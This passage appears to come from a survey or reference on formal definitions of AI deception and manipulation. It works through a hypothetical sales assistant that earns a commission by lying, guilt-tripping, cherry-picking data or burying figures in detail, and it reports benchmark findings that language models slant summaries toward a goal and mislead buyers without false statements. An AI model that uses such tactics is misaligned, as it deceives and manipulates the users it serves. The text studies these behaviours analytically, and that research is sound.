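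In the shop example, if we treat the customer's buying rule as fixed, the message can affect the purchase, and therefore the commission, along two paths. One runs through how bad the customer would feel about refusing, and the other through the failure rate the customer believes. Both paths pass the test, so it flags plain information as readily as guilt.

A path only shows that an incentive is possible for some choice of numbers. The exact definition uses the same kind of nested calculation as the clicks example. Take an optimal policy $\pi^*$, and let the variable $X$ alone take the value it would have had after some other decision $d$. There is an incentive to control $X$ if, for every optimal policy,

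$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U].$$

Suppose the commission is 1 and the assistant can send only (c) or (d). Its best choice is (c), which earns 1. If we keep (c) but reset the felt cost to 0, its value after (d), then refusing costs the customer 40, the sale falls through, and the assistant earns 0. So the assistant has an incentive to control the customer's guilt.

If the assistant can also send the lie (a), doing so is optimal too. Resetting the felt cost makes no difference when it sends (a), because refusing costs 120 even without guilt. The definition requires a difference under every optimal policy, so the incentive to control guilt disappears. There is no incentive to control the believed rate either, since (c) makes the sale whether the customer believes 10% or 30%. Under this definition, an assistant with two separate ways to make the sale has no incentive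 to control either variable by itself. An auditor would probably want to use the cruder path test, at least as a warning.

Neither version identifies manipulation. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a tutoring system that chooses the order of maths exercises. It would be useless without an incentive to change what students believe, but it isn't necessarily manipulating them. A system can also manipulate people without an incentive to do so, for example by imitating manipulative text or, with very low probability, by behaving randomly before any training.

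Adding intent to the definition would exclude accidents. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that, while trying out actions at random, once does something covert, harmful and incentivized. To them, it seems too lax to call this manipulation, because the system doesn't do it consistently. But there is no consensus on how to measure intent in an AI system, and the causal account of intention from the deception literature is one of several candidates.

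### Concealment as part of the plan

Leturc and Bonnet (2020), in *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations*, define manipulation as deliberately using someone as an instrument while making sure to conceal this from them. They express the definition in modal logic, which adds operators such as "knows that" to ordinary logic. It is more exact about concealment than the other proposals, though it isn't a causal model.

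They write $K_j\varphi$ for "$j$ knows that $\varphi$", $E_j\varphi$ for "$j$'s actions lead to $\varphi$", and $E^d_i\varphi$ for "$i$ deliberately brings about $\varphi$". The deliberate operator leaves out side effects, such as the loss of Alice's car in the garage fire. Leaving aside a term for whatever else $i$ is trying to do at the same time, the simplest kind of manipulation is

$$E^d_i\left(E_j\varphi \land \neg K_j E^d_i E_j\varphi\right).$$

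In words, $i$ deliberately brings about two things together: $j$'s actions lead to $\varphi$, and $j$ doesn't know that $i$ deliberately arranged this. In other variants, $j$ acts deliberately, or $i$ prevents an action instead of causing one, or $j$ doesn't believe, rather than doesn't know, that $i$ deliberately arranged this.

Their example is an online seller who says that the customer can trust them about the product's quality and is free to check. In one situation, the seller is building trust to get the customer to buy. In another, the customer trusts the seller and buys, but the seller hasn't deliberately influenced the purchase. The customer can't tell which situation they're in, so they don't know about the influence. If the seller is in fact building trust to get the sale, and intends the customer not to know this, the seller is manipulating them.

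In a third situation, the customer buys without trusting the seller and knows that the seller intended them to buy. The logic classifies this as coercion. Leturc and Bonnet explain coercion as influence by open pressure, but their formula has no term for pressure. It requires only that $i$ deliberately gets $j$ to act deliberately and to know about this influence. A salesperson who makes a good case, and makes sure the customer knows it is a sales pitch, would therefore seem to count as coercing the customer.

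The formula for manipulation has no term for reasoning either. It covers hidden influence, which isn't quite the same as impaired reasoning. Under this formula, an adviser who hides the fact that they are steering someone is manipulating that person, even if they use only accurate and relevant facts. Sending the guilt appeal (c) to a customer who sees exactly what the assistant is doing does not count as manipulation.

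Researchers who work on causal incentives sometimes use a shorter definition of manipulation, "intentional and covert influence". It resembles a definition by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, which also requires that the influence exploit weaknesses in the target's decision-making. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) adopts their definition. A causal model can represent whether influence is intentional, but covertness is harder to define precisely.

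It isn't clear what has to be hidden for an influence to count as covert. Klenk asks whether it is the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or the way the message came about. If it is the way the message came about, any unlabelled AI-written text would be manipulative. Covertness also depends on the audience, since one customer will recognise an appeal that works on another unnoticed. Carroll and colleagues consider asking people whether they were aware of an influence, but people can be mistaken about this, and the question may prompt them to say yes.

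A defender of the formula can reply that a recommender doesn't have to aim to be covert. If training rewards results and nothing steers the system away from covert means, it may well end up using them because they are easiest. This seems to explain how covert influence arises, but we still need a way to determine which influences are covert.

### A route test

The test below is this reference's reconstruction from these parts, not a published definition. Its main operation comes from Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They call part of an agent's environment "delicate" when it is hard to specify what it should be like and easy to damage by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. To find how much of an action's reward doesn't depend on the delicate part, they recalculate the reward with that part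 held at the value it would have had after a default action. They use this method to train agents, but we can also use it to classify influences.

Two changes are necessary. We look at the target's decision instead of the agent's payoff, because the question is what happened to the target. And we don't treat beliefs as delicate in themselves, or else giving someone good evidence would count against the signaller. Instead, we split what the message does to the customer into two variables:

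- $L$, what the customer learns from the message, meaning the evidence it gives them;
- $Z$, the customer's state, including mood, attention and fatigue.

The message affects both $L$ and $Z$. Together they determine the believed failure rate $p$, since a tired person may draw the wrong conclusion from good evidence. $Z$ also determines how bad refusing would feel, $g$. The decision depends on $p$ and $g$ as before. The evidence path runs from the message through $L$ and $p$ to the decision, and any path through $Z$ is a non-evidence path.

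A message $m$ is manipulative, on this test, if the decision $D$ would change once we held the state at its neutral value $z_0$ and left the message as it was:

$$D_m \neq D_{m,\,Z=z_0}.$$

For now, "neutral" can mean the state that the customer would be in after a short, plain message such as (d).

| Message | Cost of refusing, as sent | Cost of refusing, state neutral | Decision | Manipulative? |
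|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) false 30% | 120 | 120 | Buys either way | No |
| (c) true 10%, then guilt | 110 | 40 | Buys, but would refuse | Yes |
| (d) true 10% | 40 | 40 | Refuses either way | No |
| (e) true 10% amid too much detail | 120 | 40 | Buys, but would refuse | Yes |

The customer who is lied to in (a) is already thinking clearly, but about a false figure, so helping them think clearly would change nothing. The customer in (c) knows the true rate and buys only out of guilt. The customer in (e) has a false belief, like the one in (a), but formed it because they lost track of what was being said.

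The result for (e) assumes that an alert customer would have worked through the figures and arrived at 10%. If even rested customers couldn't have followed them, holding fatigue at its neutral value wouldn't help, and the message wouldn't count as manipulative. It would be more like the coordinates in SmartVault, which the operator can't read in any state of mind. Applying the test to a long, difficult message therefore requires knowing something about how people cope with it, which the text alone doesn't show.

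The test misses some guilt trips because it checks only whether the decision changes. If the guilt in (c) were worth only 50, refusing would cost 90 and the customer would refuse, so the test would find no manipulation, though most people would say that the assistant had tried. If the assistant combined the lie with guilt worth 70, refusing would cost 190. Without the guilt it would still cost 120, so the customer would buy anyway and the test would again find no manipulation. Comparing the costs of refusing instead of the decisions would show that the guilt added 50 in the first case and 70 in the second. But the tone of almost any message affects mood at least slightly, so someone would have to decide how much is too much.

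Choosing the neutral state is a bigger problem. Suppose a human salesperson has already spent an hour with the customer, who feels bad about it, so refusing has a felt cost of 70 before the assistant writes anything. The assistant sends (d), the plain truth, and the customer buys because refusing would cost 110. If "neutral" means no guilt at all, fixing the customer's state at neutral changes the decision, and the definition counts an honest message as manipulative. It seems better to use the state this customer would have been in anyway. But then an assistant that saves its offers for exhausted customers doesn't count as manipulative either, unless the causal model includes the timing as part of the assistant's decision.

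Carroll and colleagues raise a similar difficulty about recommenders. To know how a user would have changed without the recommender, we have to specify what would have happened instead. The user might have seen random posts, posts in reverse chronological order or a competitor's choices, or might not have used a platform. These alternatives can give different answers, and choosing between them involves value judgements.

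Farquhar and colleagues' method also has a practical limit. They note that experiments can't in general identify the path-specific effects it uses beyond a single time step. A shop could perhaps estimate how much of one message's effect runs through the customer's mood. But in a long conversation, each reply affects the mood in which the customer reads the next, so the shop would have to rely on its model of the customer.

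### Cases against each ingredient

The route test defines manipulation solely as bypassing or impairing reason, so it doesn't require covertness, harm or intent. There is a counterexample to address for the definition and for each of the three omissions.

**Bypassing.** A smoker who already knows the risks picks up a packet of cigarettes, sees a picture of a diseased lung on it, and puts the packet back. The picture gives the smoker no new information and works through fear or disgust. If we hold those feelings at neutral, the smoker buys the cigarettes, so the picture is manipulative on the route test. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites pictures like this, an example from the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, as influence that is neither rational nor obviously manipulative.

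We could accept the result, as Kenton and colleagues do for their own definition, or require that the state make the person's reasoning worse. The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that an emotion is faulty when it doesn't fit the situation, and that attention is faulty when it dwells on something less relevant to the choice. Fear probably fits the prospect of lung disease, but guilt about taking up a chatbot's time probably doesn't fit anything. In the model, we could work out what the person would choose if their beliefs were accurate and no option felt bad to choose, and count only influence that moves them away from that choice. This would include the guilt in (c) but not the picture.

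This version gives more intuitive results, but someone has to specify which feelings are fitting and which reasons matter. The encyclopedia raises the same objection to philosophical accounts of this type, since there are moral, prudential and several other kinds of reasons, and a person's feelings might fit some but not others.

**Harm.** The stricter version would also excuse guilt-tripping someone into a good choice. Suppose the customer believes that 10% of the devices fail when the true rate is 40%, and the assistant uses guilt alone to sell the plan. Going without it would cost 160 on average, so the customer gains 60 by buying, whereas in the original example they lost 60. The customer thinks and feels the same in both cases, and it would be odd if whether they were manipulated depended on the true failure rate, which had no effect on their decision.

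Benevolent nudges have the same structure. Many more people register as organ donors when the form enrols them unless they opt out, because of inertia and the effort of changing a default. Carroll and colleagues note that one might call this beneficial manipulation, or might call it harmful because it overrides people's deliberation. Defenders of nudges reply that a form has to have some default, just as a surgeon has to describe an operation by either its survival rate or its death rate. The encyclopedia's answer is that passengers on a crowded train will inevitably bump into each other, but this doesn't entitle anyone to shove a rival out of the door on the way to a job interview. The donor form also raises a different problem for the route test, because if every version has some default, it is not obvious which one leaves people in a neutral state.

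**Covertness.** Suppose the assistant flatters a customer so openly that the customer knows exactly what it is doing. They enjoy it anyway, and refusing comes to feel like a loss of 65. That brings the total to 105, so they buy. This isn't manipulation by Leturc and Bonnet's definition, because nothing is hidden. It is manipulation under the route test, because the customer would refuse without the pleasure of being flattered.

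Carroll and colleagues lean the other way, arguing that someone who is aware of an influence and meaningfully assents to it has been persuaded, while someone who is aware but doesn't assent has been coerced. Neither description fits the flattered customer very well. They may not endorse buying a repair plan because of a compliment, but they could easily have said no. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* defines manipulation as covert but follows Blumenthal-Barby in including a "reason-countering" kind, which stirs up emotions that the target is conscious of. Including this kind is consistent with the definition only if something other than the emotion is hidden. Klenk also objects on moral grounds that if manipulation stops being manipulation once the victim notices it, the burden of preventing it shifts from the manipulator to the victim. Whether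 open influence can be manipulative is still disputed, and a definition shouldn't settle that question unintentionally.

**Intent.** Some web tools test several page designs and automatically keep whichever sells most. The winning design may wear customers down even though nobody intended it to. Klenk proposes indifference as the criterion instead of intent. On this view, influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective and the choice of method isn't explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the target. Applying this to an automated system requires asking what purpose its chosen method serves.

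The indifference view handles the web tool well, and it doesn't require anyone to know what the customer is thinking. But it classifies how the assistant chose a message more than the message itself. Suppose the plan cost 30 and the assistant sent the plain true rate only because that message sold the plan. The customer would learn the truth, weigh it properly and buy something worth having, yet on the indifference view the assistant would still have manipulated them. That may be a fair criticism of the assistant, but it is hard to say how the customer was wronged.

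### Testimony and rules of thumb

Klenk also objects that defining manipulation as bypassing reason would include too many ordinary influences. People mostly accept what others tell them if the source seems credible, without consciously reasoning about it. They also rely on heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as favouring the option they recognize. If bypassing reason means bypassing conscious deliberation, the definition would count most testimony and influence through many useful heuristics as manipulation, even though a stranger who tells someone the time isn't manipulating them.

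A defender can answer that what matters is whether the influence responds to evidence, not whether it is conscious. A customer who takes the assistant's word for the failure rate may not deliberate about it, but would probably trust the assistant less after learning about the commission. Similarly, Klenk himself says that relying on recognition is rational when recognition correlates with what one is trying to judge. Influences like these belong on the evidence path, through $L$, even when they are quick and automatic. The route test gives the same result, since (a) is testimony and the customer's decision doesn't change when we hold their state at neutral.

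This answer works only if we can tell which path an influence takes, which will sometimes be hard. If the assistant mentions a brand twenty times, the resulting familiarity might be evidence, though bad evidence, that the brand is popular, or it might just be a change in the customer's state. Carroll and colleagues warn that causal diagrams depend on choices like this, and that the boundary between a person's beliefs and preferences may not be clear. The way someone draws the diagram could therefore decide in advance whether an influence counts as manipulation.

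We could sort such cases with a test from the 2022 definition of deception, which requires the signaller's influence to vanish once the target can see the truth. Suppose we tell the customer that the assistant repeats the brand name to everyone and that the repetition isn't evidence of quality. If the familiarity stops affecting their choice, they were treating it as evidence, and if it still affects their choice, it was acting through their state. The influence of guilt would usually survive this kind of correction, while that of ordinary trust in testimony usually wouldn't.

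The two paths can also combine. Suppose the customer knows about the commission and discounts the assistant's false 30% to 20%. Refusing would then cost 80, and they would refuse. If the assistant first spends ten minutes being charming, they might become less wary and accept the full 30%, so that refusing costs 120 and they buy. If their state is held at neutral, the cost returns to 80 and they refuse. The false figure reaches the customer as testimony, but it makes the sale only because the charm affected their judgement, so this lie, unlike the one in (a), is manipulative on the route test.

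## True statements and wordless cues that mislead

Two of the shop assistant's messages contain nothing false but convince the customer that 30% of the devices fail. Message (b) gives a true figure about devices that people handed in for inspection. Message (e) gives the true rate of 10%, but among so many other accurate figures that the customer loses track. Philosophers disagree about whether messages like these are deceptive, manipulative or both.

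### Ways to mislead without saying anything false

A true statement can mislead through false implicature, as in Barb's answer about the party. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives a commercial example. A shopper who wants a touchscreen asks about a laptop's display. The support agent knows that it isn't a touchscreen, but replies that it has "a vibrant, responsive panel that feels intuitive and modern", which suggests that it is one.

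A speaker can also mislead by selecting evidence that is true but unrepresentative. The hearer goes wrong by relying on assumptions about how the world usually is, not about how people usually talk. Abdulhai and colleagues imagine a seller who truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms. Because houses with many bathrooms usually have many bedrooms, the buyer wrongly infers that this one does too.

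Framing presents the same facts in a more appealing form. Cohen (2018), in *Manipulation and Deception*, describes two neighbouring shops that charge 3% more for paying by card. One calls the difference a surcharge for cards, and the other calls it a discount for cash. The owner who advertises the discount expects most people to conclude, wrongly, that his shop is cheaper. The example works only if the final prices match, such as 100 in cash and 103 by card at both shops. The labelled price is then 100 at the shop with the surcharge and 103 at the shop with the discount. If both shops labelled the item 100, the one with the discount really would be cheaper.

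Overload works by giving people more accurate detail than they can absorb, as in (e). Cohen mentions doctors who disclose so much before a treatment that the patient misunderstands what it involves.

Some cues mislead without asserting anything. In one of Cohen's examples, a company makes its tranquillizers blue because people associate blue with calm. The public then falsely believes they are more potent than a rival's orange pills, which contain the same drug. In another, a homeowner makes a house smell of fresh pine, and potential buyers value it above the market price. A jingle can have a similar effect even when every word of the advertisement is accurate.

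### Wrong data and disturbed judgement

Cohen starts from two descriptions of deception that sound alike: intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief, and convincing someone of a falsehood. Most definitions use the idea of causing a false belief. Cohen argues that only convincing someone of a falsehood is deception:

1. Causing a false belief isn't always deception. Someone who implants a belief by stimulating a person's brain hasn't deceived that person, because deception has to engage the victim's judgement.
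2. Judgement can go wrong through its content, when it works normally on wrong data, or through its form, when something disturbs how it works. Deception supplies wrong data, while manipulation disturbs the working.
3. A colour or a smell expresses no proposition, so it is neither true nor false and can't supply false data. If it misleads people, it must do so by disturbing their judgement.
4. A true message can't supply false data either, so it too must mislead by disturbing judgement.
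5. Even a false message deceives only if the hearer takes it to justify the false belief. Suppose a hearer finds a claim unbelievable, but accepts it because the speaker surely wouldn't risk such a lie. Cohen calls this manipulation, since the hearer's mistake was about the speaker's boldness.

Framing, overload, jingles, blue pills and pine scent are therefore manipulation but not deception, even when the person using them wants to cause a false belief.

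On this account, deception can be wordless. In an example from Immanuel Kant, a man packs his suitcase in plain view so that people will think he is leaving on a journey. His packing conveys a false proposition because onlookers know that packing usually means a trip, whereas the color blue doesn't mean "more potent" in the same way.

Step 4 also allows for false implicature, because Cohen counts a false implicature as a falsehood. The test is how competent hearers would normally understand the speaker in that context. The laptop agent therefore deceived the shopper, although no single phrase was false.

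Cohen thinks the classification matters morally. Not telling people falsehoods is a negative duty, a duty to refrain. Making sure their judgement is sound would be a positive duty, a duty to help, and positive duties are weaker or don't exist. Much manipulation is also innocent. People smile to ease a conversation and wait for a good moment to ask a favour, and a pill company that tried to disclose the possible effect of every colour, size and brand name would only confuse everyone. This reasoning suits the pills, which have to be some colour, but it suits (e) less well, because the assistant caused the customer's confusion rather than just failing to clear it up.

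### Does manipulation exclude deception?

On the traditional view, intentionally causing a false belief is enough for deception. The philosopher Vladimir Krstić defended this view in 2024 by attacking the argument that had led others to abandon it. According to the strongest version of that argument, behaviour that compromises someone's reasoning is manipulative rather than deceptive, while behaviour that exposes them to misleading evidence, which then justifies a false belief, is deceptive rather than manipulative. Krstić also points out that the traditional view fits our most basic intuitions about deception.

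The weak point is "but not", because a single act can both supply wrong data and disturb judgement, even though these are different causes of error. An assistant that charms a customer into trusting a false failure rate does both. By 2023, Cohen himself was arguing that deception and manipulation partly overlap. Showing that overload disturbs judgement therefore shows that it is manipulative, but not whether it is also deceptive.

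To settle that, Cohen needs the further claim that deception requires a falsehood. He supports it partly by saying that calling the whole truth deceptive would defy common sense. That is persuasive for a doctor who explains too much, but less so for an assistant that writes at length so that the customer will come away with the wrong number. A customer who found out might well complain of being deceived.

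Step 4 has a separate problem, because data can be true but unsuitable for the purpose. Someone who has no reason to suspect that a sample is unrepresentative may be reasoning well when they draw the obvious conclusion from it. Nobody told them a falsehood and nothing disturbed their judgement, so neither half of the distinction fits. Cohen could reply that quoting a sample implies that it is representative, so this is a false implicature. That reply often works in conversation, but it is harder to apply to a shop that leaves a crate of broken devices where customers will see it, unless leaving out a crate is more like packing a suitcase than colouring a pill.

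Wehofsits (2023), in *The relationship between self‐deception and other‐deception*, gives a condition that handles such samples better. Under this condition, a deceiver causes a belief by providing evidence she believes is fake or insufficient. The inspection figure in (b) is insufficient evidence about devices in general, so using it this way could be deception whatever it implies. Message (e) probably wouldn't be deception, since it contains everything the customer needs.

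The traditional view has problems too. Its defenders must either accept that brain stimulation can be deception or add a condition about judgement or evidence to exclude it. They must also say that the pill company deceives people if it wants them to overrate its pills. That sounds harsh, although deception need not be seriously wrong. The company also deceives people only if their belief is false, and people who expect blue pills to calm them may be partly right if the expectation itself calms them.

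So Cohen has identified a real difference between mechanisms, but it doesn't show that a manipulative message can't also be deceptive.

### What the formal definitions count

The formal definitions of deception agree with the traditional view, because neither depends on whether a signal is true. Let $\phi$ be the proposition that more than a quarter of the devices fail, which is false. The customer buys after reading (b). They would also buy if they learned that $\phi$ was true, but would refuse if they learned that it was false. The assistant would send (b) whether $\phi$ was true or false, so it doesn't count as believing $\phi$. It also intends the sale, because it earns a commission of 1 by sending (b) and would earn the same by sending the plain truth if the customer were certain to buy.

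The same reasoning applies to the lie in (a) and the flood of figures in (e). It also applies to the cash discount, the scent and the pills, as long as the seller is trying to make the sale and the buyer would choose differently if they knew the truth.

The incentive-based definition also requires that the influence disappear once the target can see the truth, which helps classify wordless cues. A buyer might know the exact market price of the pine-scented house and pay extra because she likes the smell. The scent still influences her, so by this definition the seller has no incentive to deceive her about the market price.

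The route test gives more varied results. False implicature and selected evidence aren't manipulative on this test, because a calm, rested customer would draw the same conclusion. Overload is manipulative if a rested customer could have followed the figures.

Framing is harder to classify. Cohen considers the cash discount manipulative because it exploits people's tendency not to think things through, but exploiting carelessness is different from causing it. If customers would skim the sign however the owner worded it, skimming is part of their neutral state, and holding that state fixed changes nothing. Under the test, the sign is manipulative only if the word "discount" makes customers less careful, perhaps by pleasing them.

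Colour and scent can also influence a buyer either as evidence or through mood. A buyer who infers from the smell of pine that a house is well kept is treating the scent as evidence, though it is bad evidence. The scent might instead make the buyer feel good, so that they rate everything about the house more highly.

The table assumes that the speaker intends the resulting decision.

| Way of misleading | Cohen's classification | Intention-based definition | Route test |
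|---|---|---|---|
| False implicature | Deception | Deception | Not manipulation |
| Selected true evidence | Depends on what it implies | Deception | Not manipulation |
| Framing | Manipulation | Deception | Manipulation only if the wording alters the person's state |
| Overload | Manipulation | Deception | Manipulation |
| Colour or scent | Manipulation | Deception | Manipulation only if it works through the person's state |

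### One true figure, two customers

The figure in (b) would be true if, for example, the shop had sold 1,000 devices, of which 100 had failed, and customers had handed in 60 of the failed devices and 140 of the working ones for inspection. The failure rate would then be 30% among the 200 inspected devices but 10% among all devices sold.

One customer, Ruth, can't tell that the sample was selected, because the assistant hasn't mentioned why people hand devices in and "inspection" sounds like a routine check. She takes 30% to be the general rate and buys the plan. She wasn't tired, rushed or upset, so holding her state at neutral wouldn't change her decision, and the assistant has therefore deceived her without manipulating her.

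The assistant tells another customer, Omar, that people mostly hand in devices that already have problems. He overlooks this and also settles on 30%. Under the intention-based definition, the assistant deceives Omar too, as long as its aim was to make the sale. The definition doesn't depend on what a careful reader would have noticed. This may seem unfair to an assistant that disclosed the problem, but the assistant could have put the disclosure where it expected people to miss it.

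Whether the assistant manipulated Omar depends on why he missed the disclosure. If he had noticed it, he still wouldn't have known the true rate, but he would have discounted the stated figure to, say, 15%, which is too low to make the plan worth buying. If the assistant distracted him with a countdown to the end of an offer, the message was manipulative, because he wouldn't have bought the plan with his attention in its neutral state. But if he skims everything he reads, he was already in his neutral state when he decided to buy, so the message wasn't manipulative.

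On Cohen's account, the assistant probably deceives Ruth but not Omar. Quoting the inspection figure to Ruth falsely implies that it is representative. The disclosure cancels that implication for Omar, whose mistake comes from his own lapse. If the assistant was counting on that lapse, it still manipulated him.

Message (e) is both deceptive and manipulative. Suppose that a fifth of the devices were made in an early year and that 30% of those fail, compared with 5% of the rest. The overall failure rate is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. The assistant states all of this accurately, but among dozens of other figures, and the customer remembers the 30%. The customer buys, but would have noticed the 10% and refused if they had been thinking clearly.

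| Case | Believed rate | Believed rate, state neutral | Decision, state neutral | Deceptive? | Manipulative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (b) to Ruth, who can't know | 30% | 30% | Buys | Yes | No |
| (b) to Omar, who skims everything | 30% | 30% | Buys | Yes | No |
| (b) to Omar, whom the assistant distracts | 30% | 15% | Refuses | Yes | Yes |
| (e) | 30% | 10% | Refuses | Yes | Yes |

The two verdicts on (e) depend on different facts. If training had rewarded the assistant only for completeness, not for sales, it wouldn't have intended the purchase. Like the coordinates in SmartVault, the long answer would no longer count as deception, but it would still be manipulative under the route test.

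### The speaker who mentions plane crashes

Carroll and colleagues give an example of manipulation by telling the truth. A speaker who doesn't want someone to board a plane tells them about real, recent plane crashes. If the hearer stays at home, it isn't obvious which of their beliefs is false.

The hearer probably doesn't think that this flight will crash. They may think that flying is unusually dangerous at the moment, which the speaker implied by raising the subject. If that is false, Cohen would count this as deception. Or they may only have raised their estimate of the risk, say from one in a million to one in a thousand. The new estimate is less accurate, though it isn't a false belief in the everyday sense. *Functional Analysis of Human Deception* allows for this by defining misleading as causing either a false belief or a less accurate degree of belief. The hearer may also be frightened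 without having changed their estimate at all.

Defining belief as acceptance gives a stranger answer. The hearer stays at home, as they would if they learned that the flight would crash, and they would have flown if they had learned that it wouldn't. They therefore count as believing that it will crash, even if they would put the chance at one in a thousand, and that belief is false if the flight lands safely.

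The definition does not count an engineer who sincerely warns passengers about a 5% chance of engine failure as a deceiver, even though the same reasoning seems to apply to her, because it also requires that the signaller not believe $\phi$. She would drop the warning if she learned that the flight would be safe, so by the same test she believes $\phi$ too. The speaker who just wants to keep someone off the plane would mention the crashes regardless, and so does not believe $\phi$ by that test. The definition therefore separates the two speakers correctly, but it does so by attributing to the hearer and the engineer a belief that neither would admit to.

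The route test depends on what the hearer would do after learning the actual accident rate. If they would board, the stories probably misinformed them. If they would still be too frightened, the stories worked at least partly through fear.

### Measuring distortion in accurate text

Language models also slant accurate information when given a reason to. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026), a benchmark published in June, tested 12 model configurations on 160 scenarios. Each scenario involves a decision, such as whether a family should choose an insurance plan, and provides three favourable facts and three unfavourable ones. Each model summarised the facts twice. One prompt asked for a concise summary to help with the decision. The other also gave the model an institutional role and a goal, such as increasing enrolment. Neither prompt asked the model to mislead anyone.

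When given a goal, the models still mentioned 98.5% of the unfavourable facts, down from 99.6%. The order and wording changed more. On average, favourable facts moved ahead of unfavourable ones in the equivalent of about one pair in ten. The wording shifted towards the goal by 0.202 on a scale from −1 to 1, a statistically significant shift for all 12 configurations. One summary described a family's maximum annual cost as "just $8,900" and called a rule that covered out-of-network care only in emergencies an "emergency safety net". It also said the rule kept premiums low, which wasn't among the facts, so not all of the slant came from true statements.

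In these scenarios, the models relied far more on framing than on selecting evidence. The task may partly explain this, because leaving out one of six short facts is easy to notice. A model summarizing a long report would have more opportunity to choose which facts to include.

The scores compare texts and don't show what any reader came to believe. Giannouris and colleagues partly addressed this by having two annotators compare 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which summary was written with the goal. For the 25 pairs with the highest distortion scores, 56% of judgements picked the summary written with the goal as giving too favourable an impression, compared with 14% for the 25 pairs with the lowest scores. The scores therefore track something people recognize as misleading. But the annotators could see all six facts, so they weren't in Ruth's position.

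Abdulhai and colleagues tried to measure beliefs themselves. They generated conversations in which one language model sells a house, advises a patient, raises money or bargains with another. A model then estimates what the listener believes about a list of features. If $w$ is the list of true values, $b_0$ the listener's beliefs at the start, $b_n$ their beliefs at the end and $n$ the number of the speaker's turns, then belief misalignment is

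$$R = \frac{1}{n}\left(\lVert w - b_n\rVert_1 - \lVert w - b_0\rVert_1\right).$$

Each pair of bars adds up the listener's errors, so the score is positive if the conversation leaves the listener with more errors than before. If a customer starts out doubting that more than a quarter of the devices fail, messages (a), (b) and (e) would each score 1, while (c) and (d) would score 0. Counting false statements would catch only (a).

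Twenty people rated 60 of these conversations for deception. Their ratings correlated more strongly with belief misalignment (0.788) than with the falsehood count (0.609), so people evidently consider more than literal truth when they judge deception. In the laptop conversation, the agent makes no clearly false claim, but the shopper ends up wrong about three of the five features.

Another of the study's examples is less convincing. A charity worker avoids mentioning that the charity has no dedicated team and hasn't yet helped 100 children. The conversation scores 0 on a count of deceptive statements and 0.25 on belief misalignment, and Abdulhai and colleagues attribute the 0.25 to these omissions. But the donor was already wrong on both points before the conversation, and the formula subtracts initial errors, so it gives no weight to leaving them uncorrected. The 0.25 comes from two new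 errors. The donor ends up believing that the charity has high administrative costs and that its next project isn't a community kitchen, even though the worker had talked about the kitchen at length. Those look like mistakes by the model that estimated the donor's beliefs.

Some of the averages also look noisy. On the house-selling task, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a misalignment score of 0.47 when told to lie to the buyer and 0.75 when told to be honest. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the instruction to be honest may have backfired, but the measure may also not be very reliable for individual models.

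Belief misalignment is a version of the result test, so it can't distinguish the clear-headed Ruth from the customer worn out in (e). It also divides by the number of turns, so if the assistant in (e) spread its figures over ten turns, the same false belief would count for only a tenth as much.

### Separate penalties for untruth and deception

Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, a paper from October, ask what happens when a speaker pays separately for saying something untrue and for misleading people. Their model has a sender, such as a manager reporting to investors, who wants the receiver's estimate of something to be as high as possible. The sender's payoff is

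$$P(r) - \frac{c}{2}(r - s - x)^2 - \frac{e}{2}\left(P(r) - \mathbb{E}[\theta \mid s]\right)^2.$$

Here $r$ is the report, $P(r)$ is the receiver's estimate of the truth $\theta$ after reading it, and $\mathbb{E}[\theta \mid s]$ is the sender's own estimate, based on private information $s$. A literally truthful report would be $s + x$, where $x$ is an error caused by the imperfection of the available language. For instance, a job applicant's grades only roughly reflect the applicant's ability. The lying cost, with weight $c$, grows as the report departs from the literal truth, and the deception cost, with weight $e$, grows as the receiver's estimate departs from the sender's.

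Lying differs from deceiving because listeners can correct for exaggeration they expect. Suppose everyone knew that shop assistants add five percentage points to the failure rates they quote. If a product's true rate were 10%, an assistant that said 15% would be lying, but customers would correctly understand 10%. If it told the truth and said 10%, they would wrongly conclude 5%.

The figures below follow from the model's equations, assuming that the sender knows the truth exactly and that the truth and the language error each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A remaining uncertainty of 1 would mean the receiver had learned nothing.

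| Lying cost $c$ | Deception cost $e$ | Average exaggeration | Receiver's remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.01 |

If both costs start at 1, raising the lying cost tenfold nearly eliminates exaggeration, but the receiver learns less because the sender sticks to the literal wording, including its errors. If the deception cost is raised tenfold instead, the sender corrects for the errors in the language, so the receiver learns almost everything, but the reports contain more exaggeration.

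Bertomeu and Cheynel find that the sender can reveal nearly everything at the lowest cost when the deception cost is high and lying is somewhat tolerated. The lying cost can't be zero, because then nothing would tie the reports to the meanings of words, and the receiver would learn nothing in the kind of equilibrium they study.

Cohen gives a real example of an untruth that informs. An official who wrote the minutes of the British War Cabinet had to record a general who often said China when he meant Russia. Changing the general's words in the minutes gave readers a more accurate idea of what he was proposing.

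Receivers in the economic model know the sender's incentives and correct for them perfectly, so their estimates are right on average. Bertomeu and Cheynel call the remaining imprecision deception, whether or not the sender intends it. Nothing in the model can tire or charm a receiver, so (e) has no counterpart in it. Message (b) has a counterpart, but Ruth could make the right correction only if she knew how assistants like this one choose their figures.

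## Lies that the hearer weighs rationally

In message (a), the shop assistant falsely says that 30% of the devices fail, and the customer buys the repair plan. The figures for (a) so far are based on the customer trusting the assistant completely, but a sensible customer will treat the 30% claim as evidence that may be unreliable.

### How much trust the lie needs

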